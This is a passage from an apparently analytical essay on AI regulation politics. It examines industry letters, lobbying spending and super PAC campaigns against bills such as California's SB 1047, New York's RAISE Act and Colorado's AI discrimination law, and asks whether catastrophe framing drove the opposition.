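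Deleting the claim that the risk is speculative would still weaken these three letters more than its length suggests. A legislator who thinks an AI-assisted biological attack is plausible may accept expensive precautions, so opponents need to give some reason to think the bill's benefits are small. Calling the risk speculative is one way to do that, but the other writers gave different reasons. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that existing law covered the worst acts, while NVCA and Daylami's coalition argued that conflicts with federal rules would add burdens without making people much safer.

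Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, also attributed the opposition to liability, telling The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried companies. Gandhi had a reason to portray the companies as avoiding responsibility, but could just as easily have accused them of smearing the bill's supporters.

CalChamber gave a similar explanation after Newsom vetoed the bill, when it no longer needed to persuade him. Its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) objected that SB 1047 would have made developers guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms, with significant liability if they did. This exaggerated the bill, which in its final version required reasonable care. Even in the earlier text that Andreessen Horowitz quoted, "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. CalChamber may have misread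 the duty or deliberately overstated it, but its complaint was about what the bill required of developers.

CalChamber's coalition did not raise speculative risk with the Senate committee in May, but did raise it with Newsom in September. By then Newsom had publicly warned that California could put itself at risk if it over-regulated AI and chased "a shiny object". CalChamber quoted this warning and told Newsom that SB 1047 was exactly that kind of bill. It left out his other remarks, reported by The Markup, that the state had "an obligation to lead" and that it was important to respond to AI pioneers who wanted regulation.

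This change is some evidence for Leicht's account of why opposition succeeds. The coalition already opposed the bill, and seems to have added the argument because it expected this particular reader to be persuaded. But the coalition's membership had changed since May, so the new wording might have come from a new member.

### Letters against bills without catastrophe framing

The same CalChamber lobbyist had written against a discrimination bill, AB 2930, a month before writing to the Senate about SB 1047. AB 2930, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's forerunner of AB 1018, would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for bias, tell people when using one, and sometimes let people opt out. Daylami's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024) listed 21 groups, about twice as many as the May letter on SB 1047. Seven of the ten groups that opposed SB 1047 in May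 had also signed the AB 2930 letter. Its other signers included insurers, hotels, retailers and staffing agencies, which reflects the range of businesses the bill covered.

The coalition objected to the bill's broad scope and undefined terms, to fines of up to $25,000 per violation, and to the number of public lawyers who could enforce it. The coalition asked whether a business that checked an electronic calendar before offering someone an appointment would count as using an automated tool to make an important decision. It also wanted the state to stop cities and counties from passing their own rules.

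Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. A coalition of 13 groups labelled the bill a "cost driver" in CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) and objected especially to outside audits. It feared that the few qualified auditors would charge inflated prices, and that companies would pass the cost on to consumers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summed up the coalition's concerns as breadth, workability and costs.

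The same coalition wrote that letting people opt out arguably turned AB 1018 into "a de facto ban on the technology". A staffing agency, for example, would need a second, manual process for everyone who opted out, and small firms might give up the software. AB 1018's supporters were mainly unions, consumer groups and other civil society groups, and nobody was campaigning to prohibit hiring software. Chamber of Progress may therefore have been taking advantage of ban advocacy when it accused SB 1047 of trying to halt AI development, but opponents make such accusations even when nobody is advocating a ban.

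AB 1018 also helps explain why companies kept opposing SB 1047 after Wiener narrowed it. In August 2026, Bauer-Kahan revived AB 1018 with amendments that narrowed it substantially, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). CalChamber still opposed the bill. In its *Floor Alert* (2026), it acknowledged that the amendments reduced some costs, but complained that the bill still covered tools that merely assisted human decisions, which it called industry's "#1 concern". It also wanted legislators to remove the required notices and let only the attorney general enforce the law. Continued opposition to a narrowed bill therefore doesn't imply distrust of doomers, since CalChamber also kept opposing AB 1018, which had nothing to do with them.

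In Virginia, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto HB 2094, a bill on discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It argued that existing law might already cover the problem, that the bill gave small businesses no explicit relief, and that different state laws were raising legal costs. NetChoice compared the bill to European regulation, which it blamed for slower growth. The head of Chamber of Progress warned that Virginia might turn from an AI hub into a "ghost town", according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*.

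The R Street Institute (2025) also opposed HB 2094, which concerned software for decisions such as hiring and lending. It told Youngkin not to legislate on "speculative future fears" about technologies that companies had not yet developed or widely deployed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, had told him a day earlier that businesses had used AI-enabled tools for decades. R Street had made a similar argument against SB 1047 when it signed the joint letter that called that bill's harms theoretical, so it evidently did not reserve the argument for bills about mass casualties.

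| Letter on another bill | Compliance cost | Broad, vague or unworkable duties | Liability and penalties | Federal policy or uniformity | Harm to small firms, startups or open models | Speculative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylami for 21 groups, AB 2930, 2024 | Brief | Main | Main | Brief | Main | – |
| CalChamber and 12 other groups, AB 1018, 2025 | Main | Main | Main | Brief | Main | – |
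| CalChamber, AB 1018, 2026 | Main | Main | Brief | – | Brief | – |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, HB 2094, 2025 | Main | – | Brief | Brief | Main | – |
| R Street Institute, HB 2094, 2025 | Main | – | Main | Main | Brief | Main |

One of these five letters calls the risks speculative, compared with three of the six on SB 1047. Eleven letters are too few for a reliable comparison, and they are not a random sample, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if catastrophe framing gave opponents an additional argument. Letters in both groups complain about cost, liability and unworkable duties. The practical problems they describe differ because the bills contained different duties, such as shutdown requirements in SB 1047 and notices to job applicants in AB 1018.

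Opponents made similar complaints about AB 2013, a 2024 California bill that required developers to publish information about the data they used to train AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes a CalChamber coalition that objected to burdensome mandates, unclear terms, liability and the loss of trade secrets. In the same document, Chamber of Progress complained that disclosure would reveal business strategies and reduce competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes a later request from the coalition to limit the bill to high-risk systems. BSA (2024), a software trade association, also objected that companies might have to reveal trade secrets. In the quoted passages, no opponent dismisses the concerns behind the bill as speculative.

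Distrust of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote AB 2013, can hardly explain the industry's opposition to it. KQED reported that TechNet and nearly every other lobbying group for major technology companies opposed the bill. Yet TechNet had named Irwin its "Legislator of the Year" in 2017, and her husband had been chief operating officer of Ring, a company owned by Amazon.

The objections also changed the bill. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, traced how legislators replaced a description of each dataset with a "high-level summary", let developers give the amount of data in general ranges, and limited the law to generative AI. Industry can thus win concessions with ordinary complaints about cost and secrecy, without tying a bill to an unpopular movement.

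### Critics outside industry

Several prominent people who did not work for the companies or their trade associations also opposed SB 1047. They would not have had to pay to comply with it, and they may have had less time than a company's lawyers to study the text. So if talk of extinction made anyone dismiss a bill whose duties they might otherwise have accepted, it was more likely to be people like these.

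Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, The Markup reported. Chamber of Progress could therefore cite "national AI leaders" among the bill's opponents. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in the field, supported it, so neither side could claim to speak for experts as a whole.

CalChamber closed its request for a veto by quoting Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". It is unclear from the phrase whether Pelosi doubted the risk or only the remedy. Eight members of California's delegation in Congress were more specific. In a passage quoted in the joint letter to Newsom, they wrote that developers could not completely control what people did with their products, and that certifying outcomes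 might require developers to invade users' privacy. This was close to industry's own argument about liability. Lobbyists quoted the parts of these critics' statements that suited them, so the quotations are a poor guide to the critics' full views.

Representative Zoe Lofgren is the clearest case of a critic who objected to the framing. Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had no compliance costs at stake. In a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, she complained that the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in its own appeal to Newsom.

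It is hard to know how much that reason mattered to Lofgren. She represented part of Silicon Valley and Pelosi represented San Francisco, so both had reason to worry about local employers. Lofgren also objected to the choice of risks the bill addressed. Describing the same duties in calmer language would not have answered this objection, because the bill would still have been about mass casualties. Wiener would have had to write a different bill, perhaps one closer to AB 2930, which the trade associations also opposed.

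Automated-decision bills had critics outside industry too. The Judicial Council of California (2025), which sets policy for the state's courts, opposed AB 1018 unless legislators amended it. But no one as well known as Pelosi publicly criticized AB 1018. Catastrophe framing may have helped make SB 1047 a national controversy, although the bill would have attracted attention anyway because it directly affected the country's most valuable AI companies.

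### Shared wording and changing positions

Many of these letters were not written independently. NVCA's account of what SB 1047 required of developers closely follows a sentence that Daylami had written for the trade groups three months earlier. Daylami's letter on AB 2930 and CalChamber's on AB 1018 both contain the appointment calendar example and a warning about conflicting rules in 482 municipalities. CalChamber's August 2025 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee about AB 1018 opened with almost the same words as its April letter. Similar complaints about different bills may therefore show only that one lobbyist reused a draft. Even then, the complaints had to fit the new bill, and the member groups had to sign them again.

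Opponents also changed their opinion of a law when that was useful. CalChamber's coalition objected to AB 2013 as burdensome and asked for changes. A year later, after AB 2013 had passed, CalChamber (2025) opposed another bill on training data, AB 412, arguing that it would upset AB 2013's "careful balance". Legislators had weakened AB 2013 in the meantime, so some of the approval may have been sincere. In its 2026 alert on AB 1018, CalChamber called Colorado's experience with AI regulation "a warning, not a roadmap", but also criticised Bauer-Kahan for not copying Colorado's enforcement rules.

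The number of letters on each side is also a poor measure of influence. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York legislators received 79 letters about the RAISE Act, 73 of them in support. The supporters included startups and venture capital firms as well as AI safety groups. Governor Kathy Hochul still made her signature conditional on a rewrite that removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, said he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during those negotiations, months after the legislature passed the bill.

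## What lobbying and election spending records show

Letters cost a trade association very little, so spending is a better guide to how hard companies were prepared to fight. If catastrophe framing provoked their opposition, they should have spent the most against the bills and legislators most closely tied to that framing. Public records allow only a rough test of this.

### Google's record quarter in California

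Companies that employ lobbyists in California must report their total lobbying spending to the state every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). A company that fought SB 1047 and a dozen other bills would report one sum for all of them.

Google reported more than $10.7 million for July to September 2024, the largest quarterly sum from any organisation in a decade. Most of it appears to have funded a campaign against two journalism bills, not SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed that quarter. Google paid two trade groups that opposed those bills, giving the Computer & Communications Industry Association $7 million and the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million. The two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran television and social media advertisements against the journalism bills, which would have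 made some technology companies pay millions of dollars a year to support California's news outlets.

Google did spend some money against SB 1047. After its payments to the two associations, it had a little under $1 million left for everything else it lobbied on that quarter. This is only a rough ceiling on its spending against the bill, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed SB 1047 and could have used some of Google's money against it. Still, counting the whole sum as AI lobbying probably overstates the amount at least tenfold. The mistake is easy to make because CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) mentions the $10 million Google spent in 2024 "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism" without dividing it between the two.

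Google spent far more that summer on bills that would have charged it money directly than on SB 1047. Nobody connected those bills with human extinction, so the spending fits the business-interest account. The comparison is imperfect because television advertising costs much more than sending lobbyists to meet legislators, and Google may have thought it could stop SB 1047 for less.

### California in 2025

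AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters. Meta alone spent nearly $30 million, mostly on contributions to political committees. It also spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying the state in 2010. Google reported spending more than $3.5 million to lobby on "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence", a description broad enough to cover almost any AI bill.

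The companies that build the best-known chatbots spent much less. OpenAI reported nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year of lobbying in California, and more than $155,000 in 2025. Anthropic reported more than $200,000 in 2025, also its first year. The San Francisco Public Press described that money as spent to influence SB 53, but Anthropic reports under the same rules as Google, so its total could include work on other bills.

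Meta lobbied more in 2025 than in 2024, and OpenAI's spending hardly changed. If doomers' involvement determined how hard companies lobbied, they should have lobbied more in 2024, because that year's SB 1047 had stricter duties than 2025's SB 53 and a worse reputation in industry. Meta may have had more to oppose in 2025, since legislators considered more than 50 AI bills in the session that began in December 2024, including the bills on automated decisions and children's chatbots. That explanation fits the business-interest account better.

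In June 2025, while SB 53 was pending, Google gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at the request of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Companies often make such donations to please officials, and $10,000 is a small sum for Google, but the company evidently did not see him as someone to avoid.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

In New York, a few large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023, according to state ethics commission data in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

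The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign against the RAISE Act. It spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025). State records list contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000. In one, J Strategies offered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilising them through petitions, social media and community outreach. The contracts covered lobbying in Albany and elsewhere in the state, so the records don't show how much the network spent on the RAISE Act alone.

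Online advertising records show that the network spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, and that Google displayed them more than 6 million times from late June. The network spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook between June and early August. Some of the Facebook advertisements called the bill bad for startups and gave readers a form letter to send to Hochul. On X, which does not publish what advertisers pay, the network warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs".

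In the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, the network also texted New Yorkers similar warnings about jobs and innovation, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Gounardes joked that the messages accused the bill of destroying "rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". In these accounts, the network warned the public about lost jobs and struggling startups, a message it could also have used against a bill on hiring software.

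| Spending | Amount | What it paid for | Tied to one AI bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in California, July–September 2024 | Over $10.7 million | Mostly a campaign against two journalism bills | No |
| Meta's California lobbying, 2025 | At least $4.6 million | All its state lobbying | No |
| Google's California lobbying, 2025 | Over $3.5 million | Technology funding and generative AI | No |
| American Innovators Network's New York contracts, 2025 | Over $250,000 | Lobbying and recruiting supporters across the state | No |
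| The network's Google advertisements, 2025 | Almost $60,000 | Advertisements against the RAISE Act | Yes |
| The network's Facebook advertisements, 2025 | $57,000–$70,000 | Advertisements against the RAISE Act and other bills | Partly |

Companies also tried to influence Hochul through her re-election campaign. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, donated to it. Ron Conway, an investor who backs the super PAC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Bores, on the other side, had also raised money for her. He co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests.

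### Frontier bills compared with other bills

These records cannot be used to compare spending on frontier safety bills with spending on bills about data centres, children's chatbots or automated decisions. California's totals combine them all. Many lobbyists registered to work on Colorado's discrimination law, but the number of lobbyists does not measure how much their clients paid.

Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying as intense as that on the RAISE Act since social media companies tried to stop his bill to protect children online two years earlier. He was giving an impression, and a sponsor has reason to exaggerate the opposition he faced. But both bills had the same sponsor and were in the same legislature. By his account, companies fought the social media bill about as hard, even though it had no connection with doomers.

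Bores sent companies an early draft of the RAISE Act in 2024 and another that December. He noticed that some opponents replied in detail, while venture capital groups in California proposed no changes and later became some of the bill's loudest opponents. These groups might have seen no point in negotiating if they suspected the bill's backers of wanting to stop AI. They would also have had little to gain from improving the bill if they opposed any state law.

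### Who paid for the election campaigns

Super PACs report their donors and the candidates they spend money on to the Federal Election Commission, so election spending is easier to trace than lobbying. The super PAC Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, had received $125 million by November 2026 from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Leading the Future passes much of this money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones. It supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws.

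Public First, a network on the other side, favours stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless there are adequate federal ones. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which has passed at least $24 million to super PACs. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its contributions could not be used on elections. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money reached which candidate.

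Meta concentrated on state politics. In July 2025, it transferred $20 million to a new California committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads. Particle News lists $45 million from Meta for the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for new partisan super PACs. The San Francisco Public Press describes the $65 million as going mostly to support candidates in California. Adding these figures may count some of the money twice, since the $45 million and the $20 million transferred in July add up to $65 million.

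Meta's stated purpose was to elect defenders of the American technology industry, not to defeat sponsors of frontier safety bills in particular. The money could also affect legislators without being spent. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company might use it against them. Sponsors of automated-decision bills, which TechEquity also cares about, would have the same worry.

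AI super PACs on both sides spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The better-known figure of $250 million includes $170 million in cryptocurrency money, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs had separately put more than $20 million into state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

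These groups raised more than they spent. AI companies and their leaders contributed over $180 million to super PACs and politically active nonprofits before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the elections ended.

Industry opponents were sometimes outspent. By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favour lighter regulation $22 million, according to figures quoted in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Treating the $79 million as money spent against regulation would therefore be wrong.

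### Why Leading the Future began

Press coverage of the super PAC Leading the Future gives the framing account some support. In August 2025, the Washington Post reported that the group's backers wanted to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. If that is right, the donors were thinking about more than compliance costs and wanted politicians to stop listening to people who feared a catastrophe.

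Adam Kovacevich, the head of the trade association Chamber of Progress, gave Rogelberg another explanation. He said Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation, and that without that involvement, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." His association opposed several of the bills, but he knows the industry well. On his account, a rich competitor provoked the donors by promoting state laws. Some of them may have considered Anthropic a doomer company, but it builds advanced AI itself and had not asked for a ban.

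The cryptocurrency industry had already created a similar super PAC. Fairshake, the industry's largest, spent heavily in 2024 against politicians who were sceptical of cryptocurrency, and it shares some of its leadership with Leading the Future, according to *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Cryptocurrency companies faced regulators and sceptical senators, but no movement warning that their product might kill everyone. They still spent more than twice as much as both AI networks and their allies in 2026. An industry with enough money at stake will evidently try to punish its critics even when no doomers have provoked it.

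### What the advertisements said

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group hostile to large technology companies, collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs and related nonprofits, and most did not mention AI, Jenkins reported. The group acknowledges in *Elections 2026* (2026) that it could not collect every digital advertisement, so its collection cannot show the exact share. Koltai, who studied more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, also found that they often did not mention AI.

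The super PACs instead tailored their messages to each party's supporters. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both. Public First's super PACs similarly presented one Texas candidate as a supporter of Trump and another as an opponent.

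Advertisements that don't mention AI cannot warn voters about AI doomers, so catastrophe framing cannot have been the main message of these campaigns. The omission is better evidence of voters' views than of donors'. Americans had become hostile to AI, so a super PAC that wanted its candidates to win had good reason to talk about something else.

The label was more common in online commentary. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles, most of them pro-industry and some attacking "AI doomers". One post disclosed a connection to Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future's donors, but the investigation did not establish who paid for the articles about doomers. Many of the other articles accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke" or defended chip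 sales to China.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's largest campaign is also the best evidence for the framing account. It targeted Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor. In October 2025, Bores announced a run for an open House seat in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the winner. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November, before Hochul had signed the act.

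It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Other groups also spent money on the race, including one founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, which spent $3.3 million for Bores. In all, AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million on the race, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

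Some of the super PACs' advertisements about Bores discussed AI, though most of their advertisements did not. An early one criticised laws like the RAISE Act for creating a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Others criticised Bores's former job at Palantir, a data analysis company, although one of Leading the Future's backers had co-founded the company. Later mailers and advertisements linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. According to News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), one read, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

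The Bankman-Fried advertisements came closest to attacking doomers. Bankman-Fried had been a prominent donor to effective altruism, and Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks had named him as a funder of the supposed "Doomer Industrial Complex". People who followed AI policy might have connected the advertisements to doomers, but most Manhattan voters would have noticed only that a convicted fraudster had helped Bores, which would hurt a candidate regardless of his views on AI.

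Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future probably didn't cause the defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, but WYSU also concluded that the advertising had mainly made Bores better known.

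### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores would probably not have become the main target without the RAISE Act. He was a two-term state legislator with little national profile, and Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the opposition "focused solely and wholly" on Bores's sponsorship of the bill. The bill was closely tied to catastrophe framing, so the campaign fits the prediction that companies would punish sponsors of such bills most severely.

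But targeting Bores also fits the donors' financial interests. His bill, the RAISE Act, applied only to the largest AI developers, and Leading the Future's main donors were OpenAI's president and an investor in OpenAI. Even if Bores had never mentioned a catastrophe, they would have had more reason to fight him than to fight a legislator whose bill regulated landlords or employers.

Bores's run for Congress mattered too. By October 2025, the American Innovators Network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York, including the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about 27 times that sum against Bores alone once he became a candidate. Much of that spending came after Hochul had signed the bill, too late to stop it, but defeating Bores could still keep a supporter of state regulation out of Congress, where Leading the Future wanted a single national law.

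One new member of Congress would have limited influence, however, so deterring other politicians probably explains more of the spending. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores's campaign, said the donors wanted to show members of Congress that regulating them meant "complete political destruction" (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Cass had a reason to cast her candidate as a victim, but Kovacevich, from the industry's side, agreed that super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians. Deterrence is consistent with both accounts, because a company might want to frighten off future doomers or anyone else who might impose costs on it.

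Leading the Future's spokesperson gave Janssen a different reason, saying that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war and that the group was opposing their effort to "prop up" Bores. This is hard to accept as the original motive because Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, and Anthropic announced its first contribution to Public First Action the following February. The rivalry could still explain why spending kept rising.

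The framing account explains Lasher's treatment less well. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, which is closer to advocating a ban than anything in Bores's bill. If Leading the Future mainly wanted to punish people who would stop AI, it should have targeted Lasher too, but WYSU reported that he did not attract the same attacks. Bores was the more useful example because he was the bill's main sponsor and had made AI central to his campaign, and a group that attacked both leading candidates would have struggled to defeat either. Still, the group's choice suggests that it cared more about who led the effort to regulate AI companies than about who held the most radical position.

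Leading the Future's choices in other races also extended beyond frontier safety bills. Fortune (2026) reported that in Illinois's March primaries, its affiliate Think Big and a super PAC aligned with Public First both opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy AI regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million supporting former representative Jesse Jackson Jr., who wanted his district to benefit from the AI economy, according to Common Dreams. A better comparison with Bores would be a sponsor of a costly discrimination bill in an equally prominent race, because it would show whether Leading the Future treated the two differently.

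The campaign did not obviously frighten other politicians. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, won a Republican primary for the state Senate after criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his bill. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lasher had promised on the night of his primary victory not to take direction from either AI company, and he later pledged much the same AI regulation as Bores.

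## Colorado's discrimination law, opposed without catastrophe warnings

Of the available cases, Colorado's SB 24-205 comes closest to a broad AI law with no tie to ban advocacy. Its sponsors wanted to stop software from discriminating against people. Businesses fought it for two years, until legislators replaced it.

Industry had little reason to distrust the origins of SB 24-205. The bill grew out of a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Industry also helped to shape the bill. In testimony to a Colorado Senate committee, BSA (2024), the software trade association, praised its focus on high-risk uses and suggested changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, complained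 in its testimony that key parts matched a model bill from the human resources software company Workday "almost verbatim".

### What the law required and who would have paid

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company that followed the steps in the law was presumed to have met this duty unless the state attorney general proved otherwise.

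The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers to tell deployers what kinds of data they had used to train a system, what its known limits were and how they had tested it for bias. Developers also had to inform the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

Deployers had more duties. A hospital that bought software to rank job applicants, for example, would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment of the software's effects, and would have had to tell applicants about the software before using it. Anyone it turned down could have asked for the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

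Unlike SB 1047, Colorado's law applied to employers, landlords, lenders, clinics and schools, though banks and insurers could sometimes comply by following existing rules. We would therefore expect more organisations to object to it than to a frontier safety bill, regardless of what they thought of its backers.

### A reluctant signature in May 2024

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill in April 2024 alongside a matching one in Connecticut. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

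Colorado lobbyists register whether each client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists more than 80 clients for SB 24-205. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and the state's bankers and hospitals wanted amendments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and several local chambers of commerce opposed the bill.

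Not every opponent of the bill opposed regulation, and some critics thought the bill was too weak. The attorney general's office worried that it had too few safeguards, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies could escape it by describing their software as only an aid to human judgement. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified against it at a House hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024).

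Industry won some changes before the bill passed. The original version, summarised in Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also required developers of general-purpose models to document their design and training. BSA had asked legislators to remove that requirement, and the official summary of the final law doesn't include it.

Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and wrote that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Polis, an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, shared venture capitalists' concerns about the bill, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025). A month after signing, he joined Rodriguez and the attorney general in promising to consider ways to make the law less burdensome.

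A week after the signing, 16 organisations sent Polis the letter published as AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). The signatories included TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Colorado Hospital Association and AFSA, which represents lenders. They complained that legislators had rushed the bill through in under four weeks and that the attorney general's power to write further rules left businesses uncertain. They also argued that existing laws already prohibited discrimination, and that Colorado would be at a disadvantage because Connecticut's bill had failed.

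The letter contains nothing about doomers, extinction or a pause. Chamber of Progress had complained two months earlier that SB 1047 called for "speculative fiction", so it was willing to use that kind of argument where it fitted. It joined others in opposing Colorado's law on ordinary grounds of business risk.

Rodriguez came closest to a catastrophe warning when he told the Senate that "we are in scary times with technology", but in the same speech he said that discrimination was the core of the bill. In response to the signing, TechNet's regional director, Ruthie Barko, said it was "crucial" to address AI's risks and warned that Colorado might become an island of regulation. She didn't accuse the sponsors of exaggerating the danger.

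### The special session of August 2025

Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session. With days left in the session, Governor Polis, the attorney general, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law, Kiowa County Press (2025) reported. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, blocked a delay with a filibuster, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*.

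Polis then added the law to the agenda of a special session called mainly to close a state budget gap. He cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" to reduce costs for businesses and government. Technology companies and venture capitalists also objected on grounds of cost and innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). Rodriguez told Axios that opponents were just looking "to kill my policy". He nevertheless proposed a milder replacement, SB 4, and other legislators introduced three rival bills.

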